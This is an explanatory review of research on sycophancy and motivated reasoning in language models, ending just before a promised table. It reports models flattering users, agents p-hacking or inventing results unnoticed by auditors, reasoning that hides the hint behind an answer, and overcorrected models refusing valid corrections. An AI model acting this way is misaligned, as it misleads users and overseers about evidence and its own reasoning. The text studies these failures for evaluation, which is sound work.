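In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to comment on maths solutions, arguments and poems. They asked once with no hint of the user's view, then again with a sentence saying that the user really liked the text, really disliked it, had written it or hadn't written it. GPT-4 judged whether each new set of comments was more positive than the original. If the added sentence made no difference, about half would have been more positive by chance, since comments vary from run to run. The assistants were consistently more positive about texts the user liked or had written, and more negative about texts the user disliked.

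This experiment measured how positive the comments were, but a warmer review might still contain the same criticisms. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad et al., 2026) measured verdicts instead. It gave thirteen models correct student solutions to problems about trusses, the triangulated frames that hold up many bridges and roofs. The student insisted the solution was wrong and asked where the mistake was. To separate sycophancy from inability, the researchers looked at the problems each model had solved by itself. On these, Gemini 4 Argon rejected the correct solution 1.6% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 25.5%, and GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model, 50%. The models could evidently check such work, because every model located the error at least 90% of the time when a student submitted a flawed solution and asked only whether it was correct.

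The rejection rates probably overstate sycophancy. The student in the prompt reported that friends, a professor and the textbook's answer key all disagreed with the solution, which, if the student was honest, would be strong evidence that it was wrong. The student also asked the model not to reply that the work looked right, which is close to an instruction. The experiment included no neutral question about correct work, so some of the rejections may come from a general tendency to find fault.

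Models also favour the user's opinion when choosing which arguments to raise. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people state which way they were leaning on decisions such as investments and gifts, then decide. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning, and it gave 63% more supporting arguments than opposing ones. When the researchers sent standard opening messages to 102 other models, they found a similar average slant and no sign that it was growing over time. Yet people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they talked to the chatbot than if they decided without it. The slanted advice still contained information they lacked, and some users may have expected the slant and discounted it.

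The Pander Score of Botas and colleagues measures how closely a model follows the user. For each of 349 factual claims, they had two language models write 32 prompts that implied different degrees of belief or doubt, and screened out any prompt that contained new evidence. The same two models then estimated how likely each prompt, and each response to it, seemed to consider the claim to be true. The score is 100 times the slope of the response's log-odds on the prompt's. At a score of 20, the response's log-odds shift a fifth as much as the prompt's.

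| Model | Score in conversation | Score when given a task |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |

Suppose GLM-5.2 would give a claim a 50% probability when talking to a neutral user. With a score of 28, it would convey about 60% to a user who seems 80% sure the claim is true and 40% to one who seems 80% sure it is false. With a score of 70, these figures would be 73% and 27%. The ranking of the models is fairly stable, but their scores depend on which model wrote the prompts. In conversation, every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on prompts written by GPT-5.4-mini than on those written by Gemini 3 Flash.

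The second column covers only tasks where the truth clearly mattered, and every model still went along with the user more than in conversation. This is worrying for reviews of evidence, because a user who might have asked "is this study any good?" can instead set a task with an opinion built in, such as "write up the problems with this study". Questions can also contain opinions. In *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, Kim and Torr (2025) found that models' factual accuracy shifted when a question presupposed its answer, for example by asking which health risks of the flavouring MSG scientists have proven, rather than whether it has any.

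### How far an opinion should move the model

To decide whether an update is too large, a tester can apply Bayes' rule to the opinion itself. Suppose a model gives a claim a prior of 0.70 and the user denies the claim. In separate conversations, the tester asks the model how likely such a user would be to deny the claim if it were true, and how likely if it were false. The model answers 40% and 60%. The probability of the claim should then be

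0.70 × 0.40 / (0.70 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.60) = 0.28 / 0.46 = 0.61

If the model's probability falls to 0.35, it has fallen 0.26 too far. In log-odds, it fell by 1.47, when the user's denial justified a drop of only 0.41.

The symmetry condition for even-handed updating may not detect this, because a model can overreact equally to users who assert the claim and users who deny it. The tester also needs to know how large each update should have been.

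The same calculation works for the quality of a study. The tester compares how likely the user would be to criticise the study if it were sound and if it weren't. Someone who detests wage subsidies would probably attack a favourable study either way, so their criticism should hardly change the model's rating. The job-centre worker who reports seeing the lottery go wrong would be much less likely to say so if it had been run properly, so that report should lower the rating a lot.

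The result depends on the two likelihoods, which the model itself supplies. A model that treats its users as nearly always right could answer 10% and 90% in the first example, which would justify a fall to 0.21. The calculation tests whether a model's update is consistent with its other statements, but those statements may also be biased in the user's favor. If a tester has records of how often users' opinions turn out to be right, it would be better to use those.

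Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) built a test on this principle in *BASIL*. They asked models to predict how conversations would end, whether actions were moral, and whether they were acceptable in a given culture. For each outcome, they added a piece of outside evidence, such as the country where the action took place, and elicited the prior and the likelihoods of that evidence. They then used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability the model should have reached. To test the effect of the user's opinion, they compared the model's answers when it saw no opinion, when a named stranger believed in the outcome, and when the user did, but they didn't elicit likelihoods for the user's opinion. If the user's opinion is no better evidence than the stranger's, any extra movement toward the user's opinion is sycophancy.

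| Model | Shift in log-odds from adding a stranger's opinion | Further shift when the opinion is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

GPT-4o-mini moved by 0.40 in total, but most of that came from hearing anyone's opinion. Without the stranger for comparison, all of it would have looked like sycophancy. The exact sizes aren't reliable, since the further shift for Llama 3.2 1B dropped from 1.16 to 0.35 when the researchers asked for each probability five times with random sampling. The models are also small or old by now.

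The comparison with Bayes' rule was less informative. With no opinion in the prompt, the models' stated probabilities differed from those implied by their own answers, with a root mean square error of about 0.31. The error was almost the same when the prompt included the user's opinion. An excess of 0.26 on a single question, as in the worked example, would therefore be ordinary for these models. A tester has to run many questions and check that the excess is larger with the user's opinion than without it.

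Atwell and colleagues also report that sycophancy increased the error when a model had already moved too far and usually reduced it when the model hadn't moved far enough. They describe the reduction as being right for the wrong reason, which seems fair. But the increase was almost guaranteed, because they looked at cases where the user's opinion pushed the probability up, and raising a probability that is already too high always makes it less accurate.

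A Bayesian model would also give more weight to users who know more. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found almost no sign of this. The models it tested agreed with incorrect user opinions 63.7% of the time on average, and describing the user as a beginner or advanced changed the rate by at most 4.4 points for any model. Newer models do respond to how reliable a source appears. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave two GPT-5.6 models and two Claude 5 models exam questions along with a claim that a wrong answer was right. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the prompt gave the claim's source a better record of accuracy, and credible outside sources influenced them much more than the user did. The user still had more influence than a neutral third party who made the same unsupported claim.

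### Shifts that aren't agreement with the user

Many tests count any departure from the model's first answer as sycophancy. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, show how much this can hide. They gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas, each with a seven-point scale from strongly preferring one option to strongly preferring the other, and recorded the probability each model gave to each point. They then repeated each dilemma with a reminder of the model's answer and a persuasive argument for a point one to six steps away from it.

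Two numbers matter here, the probability lost from the model's original position and the probability gained at the position the argument recommends. With invented figures, a model that starts at 2 and reads an argument for 6 might change like this:

| Position on the scale | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the argument | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| After the argument | 50% | 30% | 18% | 0% | 2% |

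The original position lost 30 points and the recommended one, 6, gained 2. The effect is therefore large if every loss of confidence counts as agreement, but close to zero if only shifts to 6 count. The model's average position moved from 2.20 to 2.74, about 14% of the four steps requested.

The real models behaved much like this when the argument was for a distant position. When the recommended position was two steps away, the newer models gave it most of the probability that their original answer lost (e.g. 70% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 80% for Qwen-3.7-Max). At four or more steps, all eight models still lost confidence in their original answer but put almost no probability on the recommended one. Their average position still moved towards it, but closed only 7% to 24% of the gap, compared with 30% to 50% at one or two steps. The change from adopting the recommended position to only losing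 confidence came at around two to four steps for older models and four to five for newer ones, except for DeepSeek-V3.2, which moved most at four steps.

So a model that becomes less confident after a strong objection hasn't necessarily agreed with anyone. The first experiment didn't even attribute the argument to the user. To test the effect of attribution, Wang and Koch planted the same position in the prompt and described it as the previous answer of the model itself, the user or another AI. GPT-4o preferred the planted position to its actual one 91% of the time when it was attributed to the model, 44% when attributed to the user and 17% when attributed to another AI. These differences were much smaller in the five newer models. The previous section covers the tendency of models to favor their own earlier answers.

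Wang and Koch regard discounting distant views as a bias that models have inherited from people, since distance isn't evidence that a view is wrong. That may be too harsh, since an extreme claim can signal an unreliable source, just as a surprising result can signal a hidden flaw. Moral dilemmas can't show which explanation is right. The pattern also mostly disappeared on 17 factual questions, so it is unclear whether it would appear in judgements of scientific evidence, which often fall between moral dilemmas and factual questions.

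A bare challenge such as "are you sure?" can also lead a model to correct a wrong answer. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) counts these corrections as well as the right answers that models abandoned after a challenge, and finds that the balance depends on how much the model may write before it answers again. A model with room to reason can respond to the challenge by rechecking its work.

Shapira and colleagues argue that sycophancy about facts is mostly ordinary updating carried too far, rather than an attempt to win approval. They told models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would, and the user's false belief had about the same effect in both cases. This is suggestive, but in both cases they also told the model that its score depended only on being correct, which may have removed any reason to please the user. A model that learned to agree with people because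 it pleased them might also keep agreeing when the user won't see the answer.

### Resisting users who are right

A model that never changes its mind will look excellent on a test in which the user is always wrong. So will one that leans against its users to avoid seeming sycophantic. Suppose a tester plants a flaw in half of a set of studies, and the user calls each study either sound or flawed, at random. The flaw is visible in the text, so the user's opinion shouldn't matter. Some invented accuracy rates:

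| Model | User is wrong | User is right |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | 90% | 90% |
| Sycophantic | 60% | 95% |
| Contrarian | 95% | 70% |

If the tester uses only studies that the user has misjudged, the contrarian model scores higher than the fair one. Including studies that the user has judged correctly shows that the contrarian model is wrong on 30% of those, where it should agree. The comparison is matched because the user's opinions are worded the same way in both kinds of study and only their correctness changes.

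*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) describes a test of this kind, in which GPT-5.1 gets 500 problems, each once with a wrong hint and once with a valid one. With each of four common methods for making the model reason or correct itself, it followed 8% to 11% of the wrong hints and accepted all the valid ones. A stricter method, which judges the reasoning process, blocked every wrong hint but also rejected 12% of the valid ones. Rejecting valid hints did little harm because the model could usually work out the answer by itself, but a reviewer who refuses to believe that caseworkers overrode the lottery can't work out independently that they did.

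The rate of overcorrection can be much higher than 12%. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports on older open models fine-tuned against sycophancy. When these models got a question wrong and the user hesitantly suggested the right answer, they accepted it only 27% to 47% of the time. Some of these refusals were reasonable, since a hesitant suggestion is weak evidence even when it is correct. Shapira and colleagues point out that an update should be judged by the support available at the time, not by how it turned out.

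Shapira and colleagues found a similar problem in current models. They compared how often each model adopted an answer when the user suggested it and when a source described as reliable suggested it. In half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggested answer was correct.

| Model | Adopts the user's answer | Adopts the reliable source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
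| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 was mainly reluctant to change its answer for anybody, which makes it look far less sycophantic than Sonnet 5. It barely distinguished the user from the reliable source. If we treat the source's suggestions as signal and the user's as noise, d′, the discrimination measure from signal detection theory, is about 0.2 for Opus 5 and 1.3 for Sonnet 5. Instructions to resist the user also made models adopt fewer of the reliable source's answers.

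Sycophancy and accepting reliable corrections may partly depend on the same weights, the numbers a network learns in training. In two small open models, Shapira and colleagues set 1,000 weights to zero, chosen only because they supported sycophantic answers. The models then also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources, though their other abilities were largely intact. The researchers found no consistent sign that these weights also produce excessive praise of users' work, so the result for factual answers may not apply to reviews of evidence.

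Some models give evidence less weight because it comes from the user. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models notes that supported the right answer to questions they had got wrong. They introduced the same note either as a reference or with the words "I think". On average, all four models corrected fewer errors after the user's version, by 7 to 15 percentage points. The difference was largest on a fact-checking dataset, where Llama 3.1 8B corrected 80% of its errors after the reference note and 56% after the user's version. On the same dataset, it abandoned 91% of its correct answers when the user suggested a wrong one and asked whether it was sure. Some discount is reasonable, because "I think" sounds less authoritative than "reference note", but it is hard to defend a model that usually gives in to a user's unsupported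 suggestion and still often ignores a user who provides evidence.

The protocol for political studies described earlier could cover both errors. The tester would present each study with a user who welcomes its conclusion, one who dislikes it and one who expresses no opinion, raising the total from 2,880 to 8,640 conversations per question. It would also help to add a user who dislikes the conclusion and gives a reason the model can check, such as a mistake in the study's arithmetic. A fair model's rating should fall when the reason is correct, but not when the user only complains about the result.

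## Preferring evidence for a conclusion the model is given a reason to reach

A user's opinion that wage subsidies are useless can be weak evidence about whether they work. A ministry that has already announced a subsidy and hopes the review will support it gives the model a reason to prefer one result, but almost no evidence for it. If learning of this hope makes the model less critical of the study that finds a gain, that looks like motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning aimed at a particular conclusion rather than an accurate one.

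### Accuracy goals and directional goals

Kunda distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, whatever it is, from directional goals, where the person wants a particular answer. Both affect which memories, beliefs and rules of inference the person uses on a problem. People with an accuracy goal favour those that seem most appropriate, while people with a directional goal favour those most likely to give the answer they want.

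In Kunda's account, though, people try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer of the conclusion they want, and they drop the conclusion if they can't. They don't notice that with the opposite goal they would have remembered other facts and applied other rules. A supporter of the subsidy might only remember that small samples are unreliable when a small study goes against them. Because the rule is valid, the bias is hard for the supporter to notice.

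Experimenters usually create accuracy goals by making mistakes more consequential, for example by warning people that they will have to justify their judgements. This reduces several biases, but in some experiments only when the warning came before the evidence. Kunda suspected that an accuracy goal could even make things worse for someone who also wants to reach a particular conclusion, because the extra effort would go into finding better justifications for it. Nobody had seriously tested this by 1990. It matters for models that write long reasoning before they answer, because more reasoning might also produce better justifications for a conclusion they have a reason to reach.

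Kunda counts any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning as a motive, and leaves open how the mind represents it. We can therefore look for an equivalent in language models without deciding whether they have feelings. It could be a prompt that states which result somebody hopes for, a hint that supplies an answer for the model to defend, or a reward during training for reaching certain conclusions. The reward is perhaps most like a human motive, because it has already affected the model when the conversation starts. It is also the hardest to study, because the same training may change what the model believes. *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) cites work by Howe and Carroll (2025) on motivated reasoning induced by reward training, but the experiments below use prompts and hints.

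### From asymmetry to motive

To conclude that a model's reasoning is motivated, one needs roughly these premises:

1. The model treats the evidence differently when it has a goal of reaching one conclusion than when it has the opposite goal.
2. The evidence itself is the same, and there are enough runs to rule out chance.
3. The goal carries no information about which conclusion is true.
4. The model is giving its own judgement, and isn't carrying out a request to argue for one side.
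5. The difference favours the goal, whichever conclusion that is.

If all of these hold, the best explanation is that the goal shaped the reasoning.

In experiments on people, it is often hard to show that the goal carries no information. Kunda describes how critics in the 1970s attributed every supposed case of motivated reasoning to prior beliefs. Smokers, for instance, found the US Surgeon General's report on smoking less persuasive than non-smokers did, but they may have already thought smoking was safer. One of Kunda's own studies makes this kind of explanation less likely. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than other women by an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. There was no such difference among men, who presumably had similar beliefs about caffeine but nothing to fear from the article, or among women when the article described the risks as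 mild.

Assigning the goal at random makes the test even cleaner. Klein and Kunda (1989) showed people a perfect performance by a man who would be their partner or opponent in a history quiz. Those who expected him to be their partner thought he was better at history than those who expected him to be their opponent.

Random assignment is easy with a model, so the prior-belief objection is much easier to answer. The possibility that the model is only arguing a side is harder to rule out. Kunda describes an experiment by Ginossar and Trope (1987) in which people judged whether a green cab had caused an accident. People typically ignore how common green cabs are, but these participants considered it when asked to answer as the green cab company's lawyer. Kunda treats this as a directional goal. But a lawyer's job is to argue for the client, even if the lawyer may privately think the cab was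 green. This objection is even stronger for language models because developers train them to do what the prompt asks.

Kunda also points out that the "lawyers" may simply have thought harder and happened to find a helpful rule. To rule this out, an experiment has to include people with the opposite goal, whom the same rule would hurt.

### When a hoped-for result is really an instruction

Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, encountered this problem with AI data analysts. They simulated five years of prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which went through a merger. Prices rose gradually by 7% to 10% in three departments and not at all in the other three, so the true average increase was about 4.2% by the end. A competent analysis that pooled all the months and departments would find about 2%.

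Fourteen models analysed the data under three prompts. The first asked the model to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. The second said the user wanted to show that they do, and the third said the user wanted to show that they don't. Most models did 30 runs per prompt, and the four Gemini models did 15. The most accurate models' estimates generally moved in the direction the user wanted. The request to show no increase strongly reduced the estimates of Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. The overall pattern was the same when Allen and Peterson relabelled the hospitals as shops.

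To the objection that a helpful assistant should take the user's aim into account, they reply that it could do so by presenting the results charitably or suggesting other analyses, without changing its conclusions. A good analyst would do that, but both slanted prompts ended with the instruction "Use the attached dataset to show this effect". A model that obeys may be acting dishonestly, or may be treating the task as helping one side of a debate, without any change in its judgement.

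Allen and Peterson also found that the models most accurate under the neutral prompt tended to give way most under pressure. They suggest the sophistication that helps a model find several ways to analyse data may also help it infer what the user wants. The simpler explanation is that more capable models are better at following instructions.

Part of the shift in the estimates may also come from a shift in conclusions, because Allen and Peterson counted a response's estimate as zero when it concluded that there was no effect. Suppose ten runs all calculate an increase of 2%, but five call it "no effect" because it isn't statistically significant. The average would fall to 1% even though every run got the same number.

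Several controls would help to distinguish a model that has a motive to reach a conclusion from one that is obeying a request to reach it. The simplest is to tell the model that the ministry hopes the subsidy works, then ask for an estimate of its effect without requesting a particular answer. As Klein and Kunda did, a tester could also attach a consequence to the result, for example by saying that the ministry will renew the research team's funding only if the subsidy works.

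A more informative control is to give the model the same prompt and data in separate conversations, but ask for the number it thinks is closest to the truth, which someone will check against the real answer. If this number matches the neutral runs' numbers, the slanted reports were advocacy. If it is slanted too, the goal has affected the model's judgement. Using data with a known answer, as Allen and Peterson did, shows that a report is wrong but not why.

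### Belief, request and search in data analysis

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, compared mild and strong pressure. Four models tested one hypothesis on each of three datasets, which covered football referees, AI-assisted programming and US political attitudes. Bertran and colleagues told every model exactly which quantity to estimate. The prompt was neutral, called the hypothesis implausible, called it plausible, asked the model to look for supporting analyses within normal practice, or openly encouraged p-hacking (trying analyses until one gives a significant result).

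Runs declared the hypothesis supported more often with the p-hacking prompt than with the prompt that called the hypothesis implausible, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the dataset. Most of the difference came from the requests to find support. Calling the hypothesis plausible rather than implausible had only a modest effect.

An AI auditor read the full record of each run and rejected those with invalid methods or invented results. It rejected 53% to 57% of the runs in which the model had been looking for support, compared with 21% to 23% of the others. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap in conclusions but didn't close it, so the auditor accepted some of the slanted analyses despite seeing every step.

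Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, examined where slant enters an analysis. They gave Claude Code and Codex, two AI agents that write and run code, survey data on whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Giving the agents an anti-immigration researcher's outlook changed their choice of methods but not their overall estimates or verdicts. Directly instructing Claude Code to look for supporting results raised the share of its runs that declared the hypothesis supported from 10% to 90%, while its estimates stayed essentially the same.

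This was possible because an analyst needs a rule to get from many estimates to one verdict, such as counting the hypothesis as supported if at least four of six estimates are negative and significant. Claude Code left the rule out rather than switching to a more lenient one. With the neutral prompt, it produced an average of 53 estimates per run, about a fifth of them negative and significant, so it usually had plenty of supporting estimates to quote. A tester who compared only the estimates would have missed this.

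Neither of these experiments found that a belief alone moved the results much, but Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) did in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*. They gave Claude Code agents one of two opposed beliefs about a question, the same data, and the same instruction to analyse it rigorously, without asking for a particular result. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, seeing its earlier results, then chose one of the hundred as its final report. The experiment covered four questions, on immigration, coffee, social media and gut bacteria, with twenty agents for each belief.

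On immigration, the agents estimated how much welfare support changes when the share of immigrants rises by one percentage point, and their estimates differed by 2.0 points between the two beliefs. Among human researchers who had analysed the same data, the gap between opponents and supporters of immigration was 2.8 points. When Miao and colleagues scrambled the data so that immigration had no real connection with welfare attitudes, the agents' estimates still differed by 0.8 points.

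The agents' notes contain an example of asymmetric scrutiny. Two agents saw nearly the same small negative association from a simple analysis. The anti-immigration agent recorded it as a consistent sign that immigration lowers welfare support. The pro-immigration agent wrote that the method "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and decided to adjust for differences between countries. This objection is good, but it applied equally to the analysis the other agent accepted. Across all the agents' analyses, the adjustment made a positive result somewhat less likely, so it wasn't a reliable way to get the answer the pro-immigration agent expected.

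The gap was close to zero in the first round, grew as the agents explored, and grew again when they chose which analysis to report. Pro-immigration agents were more likely to measure immigration by yearly arrivals, which tended to give positive results, and less likely to use the number of immigrants already in the country, which tended to give negative ones.

Ordinary review caught little of this. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 reports, and at least two of three human reviewers found none in 78% of a sample of 40. The methods may still have been unsound, since all the reviewers saw only a summary of each analysis and the humans didn't agree with each other very well. But the figures show that a reader of the summary would have had trouble telling that the agent had picked its analysis to suit a belief.

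Miao and colleagues found a large effect of belief, while Alizadeh and colleagues found none on nearly the same question. The results probably differ partly because Miao and colleagues compared two opposed beliefs and made each agent choose a single result after seeing a hundred. Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with a neutral prompt and looked at all the estimates, which leaves less room for selection. The agents also ran on different models. If the effect depends on repeated searching, a test that allows only one analysis will underestimate it.

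Because Miao and colleagues asked for no particular result, their experiment partly answers the objection about instructions. But a model playing a researcher who opposes immigration might imitate the choices such a researcher would make. Miao and colleagues also assigned the model a belief rather than a wish, so some of the extra suspicion could be reasonable. Even so, if the model chooses an analysis to fit the belief and then presents the result as what the data show, it counts the prior twice.

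Miao and colleagues also propose a way to detect such selection. They collected 4,392 analyses of the immigration data that had passed the AI review, from agents with either belief or none. A reported result's "m-value" is twice the share of those analyses that are at least as extreme in the same direction. A low value means that few other defensible analyses would have given such a strong result. The collection cost about $100, so a tester could build one for the wage-subsidy data and check whether agents that know the ministry's hopes report results further from the middle of the collection than agents that don't.

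### Repeating four studies of people

Pate and colleagues gave models goals taken from research on people. They repeated four experiments from 2013 to 2016 with ten models, asking how strongly each model supported various policies. In two of the experiments, the models also rated the strength of arguments for and against the policies.

| Policies | Directional goal | Accuracy goal |
|---|---|---|
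| A 2007 energy law | Expecting to justify one's party affiliation | Expecting to justify one's opinion |
| Fracking; carbon nanotubes | Politicised claims about the science | Warnings, corrections and requests to be accurate |
| Oil drilling; the DREAM Act, on immigrants who arrived as children | Being told that the parties are polarised | No polarisation |
| Tax cuts; an education bill | Polarisation, or a personal stake in the policy | Neither of these, and no party endorsements |

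The original experiments had 8,558 participants. Pate and colleagues aimed for 3,574 responses from each model, with at least 44 in every condition, and compared the models' average answers with those of the human participants. Where the original results were split by party, they used the Democrats' results, because language models tend to lean left.

They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which checks, for every pair of conditions, whether people and the model put the two in the same order. A tau of 1 means people and the model always agree, −1 means they always disagree, and 0 means there is no relationship. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level, and a dash marks combinations dropped because of missing answers.

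| Model | Energy law | Fracking, nanotubes | Drilling, DREAM Act | Tax, education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.53* | 0.50 | −0.26 | 0.19 |
| o3-mini | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.31* | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.25 | 0.28 | – | – |
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.30 | – | – | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.03 | – | – | −0.02 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | – | – | −0.20 | 0.03 |
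| Mistral 8x7B | 0.42* | – | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | – | – | – | 0.13 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | – | – | – | – |

Only three of the 22 correlations are significant, and none is strong. Pate and colleagues conclude that these models don't reproduce human motivated reasoning.

Only GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B answered often enough in all four studies, and the missing answers weren't random. In the energy study, Claude 3 Haiku failed to answer only in conditions with a directional goal, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku did so mostly when there was no goal, and these were the conditions the study was meant to compare. When Pate and colleagues asked five of the models to explain their reasoning first, the models gave most of the missing answers, but their results matched people's no better.

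A tau near zero does not show that a model is even-handed. Tau measures whether a model's answers rise and fall with people's, so a model could be badly biased in a way that people are not and still score near zero. In the fracking and nanotubes study, nearly all the models supported the technologies in every condition, which left little variation to correlate with people's answers. A model that ignored every argument against the technologies would also answer this way. A fair model could have a positive tau, because strong arguments should move both people and models.

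The goals may also not have given the model a reason to prefer either conclusion. Someone who expects to justify being a Democrat has a reason to agree with other Democrats, but a model without a party doesn't. The experiment mostly shows that these cues don't carry over from people to models. A test of even-handedness has to compare how the same model responds under opposite goals.

Pate and colleagues also checked whether each model's opinions followed its own ratings of the arguments. For each condition, they took the average rating of the supporting argument minus that of the opposing one, and correlated this difference with average support for the policy. In the drilling study, tau was 0.79 for people and ranged from 0.38 to 0.77 across models. In the tax study, it was 0.90 for people and ranged from 0.19 to 0.66 across models. A model's ratings are therefore an unreliable guide to how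 far the arguments moved it, which is another reason to measure both ratings and opinions.

A high correlation isn't always good, although Pate and colleagues treat the lower figures as a weakness. Someone who rates arguments purely by whether they like the conclusion would score close to 1. The tax study used the same arguments in every condition, so a fair reader's ratings should hardly have changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku were among the few models with stable ratings, and they had the two lowest correlations. The human figure of 0.90 may partly reflect party cues that moved people's ratings and opinions together.

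### Defending an answer that came from a hint

A hint can give a model a reason to reach a conclusion without mentioning what anyone hopes the answer is. Mirtaheri and Belkin gave three small open models multiple-choice questions from four standard tests, with and without a hint pointing to one of the options. The hint was an expert's suggestion, a tag in the prompt marking the "correct choice", or a planted reply in which the model appeared to have already chosen that option. The planted reply was the most effective at steering models to the hinted option, which fits the earlier evidence that models stick to answers that appear to be their own.

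Mirtaheri and Belkin called a model's reasoning "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted option, "resistant" if it kept its original answer despite the hint, and "aligned" if it would have chosen the hinted option anyway. For the expert and tag hints, they then removed cases in which the written reasoning mentioned the hint. In one remaining case, Qwen-3-8B answered A without a hint and B with a tag pointing to B, and it argued for B without mentioning the tag.

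Someone who reads only the reasoning can't easily tell whether the hint made a difference. Mirtaheri and Belkin therefore trained probes, small classifiers that make predictions from a network's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). They measured the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen motivated case higher than a randomly chosen case of another kind. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

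Probes applied before the model wrote any reasoning separated motivated cases from all others with an AUC of 65% to 82%. Mirtaheri and Belkin also compared the probes with GPT-5-nano, which read the whole prompt and response and judged whether the hint had changed the answer. Probes applied before the reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano on the harder task of telling motivated from aligned cases. Probes applied after the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano on this task, by a wide margin for Qwen-3-8B and Gemma-3-4B and a smaller one for Llama-3.1-8B.

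Mirtaheri and Belkin used another set of probes to recover which option the hint had pointed to. For Qwen-3-8B on one test with an expert's hint, these probes were 99% accurate at the start of the reasoning, close to chance (25%) in the middle, and 95% accurate near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin think the model returns to the hint as it prepares to answer. But the probes could also recover the hint at the end when the model didn't choose the hinted option, so recovering the hint doesn't show that it determined the answer.

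These results are good evidence that written reasoning can leave out something that changed the answer, but much weaker evidence of a directional goal. "Motivated" here only means that the answer switched to the hinted option. If the hint is a suggestion from a reliable expert, the model has a good reason to switch, and its fault is leaving the suggestion out of its written reasoning.

Mirtaheri and Belkin acknowledge that they don't know which features the probes use or whether those features cause the behaviour. A model that is unsure of its answer is more likely to follow a hint, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting uncertainty. GPT-5-nano is a small model, and a stronger one might find more in the same text.

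We also don't know whether the same signal appears when a model is given a hoped-for result instead of a hint. With an open model, a tester could check this fairly easily by training a probe on hints and then applying it to prompts like those of Allen and Peterson. The case for something like a directional goal would be much stronger if the probe's scores were higher for "I want to show" than for "determine the effect" before the model had opened the dataset, and if those scores predicted which runs would end with a slanted estimate.

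## Rating an argument by who is said to make it

A model can apply a different standard to an argument depending on who is said to have made it, even if nobody has said which conclusion they hope for. Suppose a researcher shows a model the same argument for ending a wage subsidy, word for word, in two conversations. In the first, the researcher attributes it to a taxpayers' group that campaigns against subsidies, and in the second, to an employers' federation whose members receive the money. The model rates the argument 7 out of 10 when it is attributed to the taxpayers' group and 5 when it is attributed to the federation.

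The obvious explanation is that the model gives more weight to arguments from taxpayers' groups than to arguments from employers. Another possibility is that it marked the argument down only because employers are unlikely to oppose their own subsidy. In that case it would mark down a taxpayers' group's defense of the subsidy just as much. The two asymmetries would run in opposite directions, so a tester who averaged over both sources would find no asymmetry.

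### Two sources and two opposed texts

To tell these explanations apart, the tester needs a second text that argues for keeping the subsidy, and has to show both texts under both names. General distrust of employers would lower the federation's rating on both texts. A penalty for unexpected positions would lower the federation's rating on the first text and the taxpayers' group's rating on the second. As with the planted flaws, the interaction separates them. Here it is the difference between the two gaps:

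interaction = (group − federation, on ending the subsidy) − (group − federation, on keeping it)

If the model rates arguments from the taxpayers' group 2 points higher whichever conclusion they support, the interaction is 2 − 2 = 0. If it instead takes 2 points off any argument from an unexpected source, the interaction is 2 − (−2) = 4.

*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) includes the raw ratings from an exploratory audit, which show how misleading it can be to test only one text. An auditing model asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o to rate the strength of policy arguments from 0 to 1, naming a different source each time. One text argued for keeping Germany's debt brake, a constitutional limit on government borrowing, and another for reforming it to allow more investment. The sources included two that normally defend the brake (the liberal politician Christian Lindner and a business-friendly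 institute in Cologne) and two that normally want more public spending (the Social Democrat Saskia Esken and the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung). The table shows the average rating for each pair of sources.

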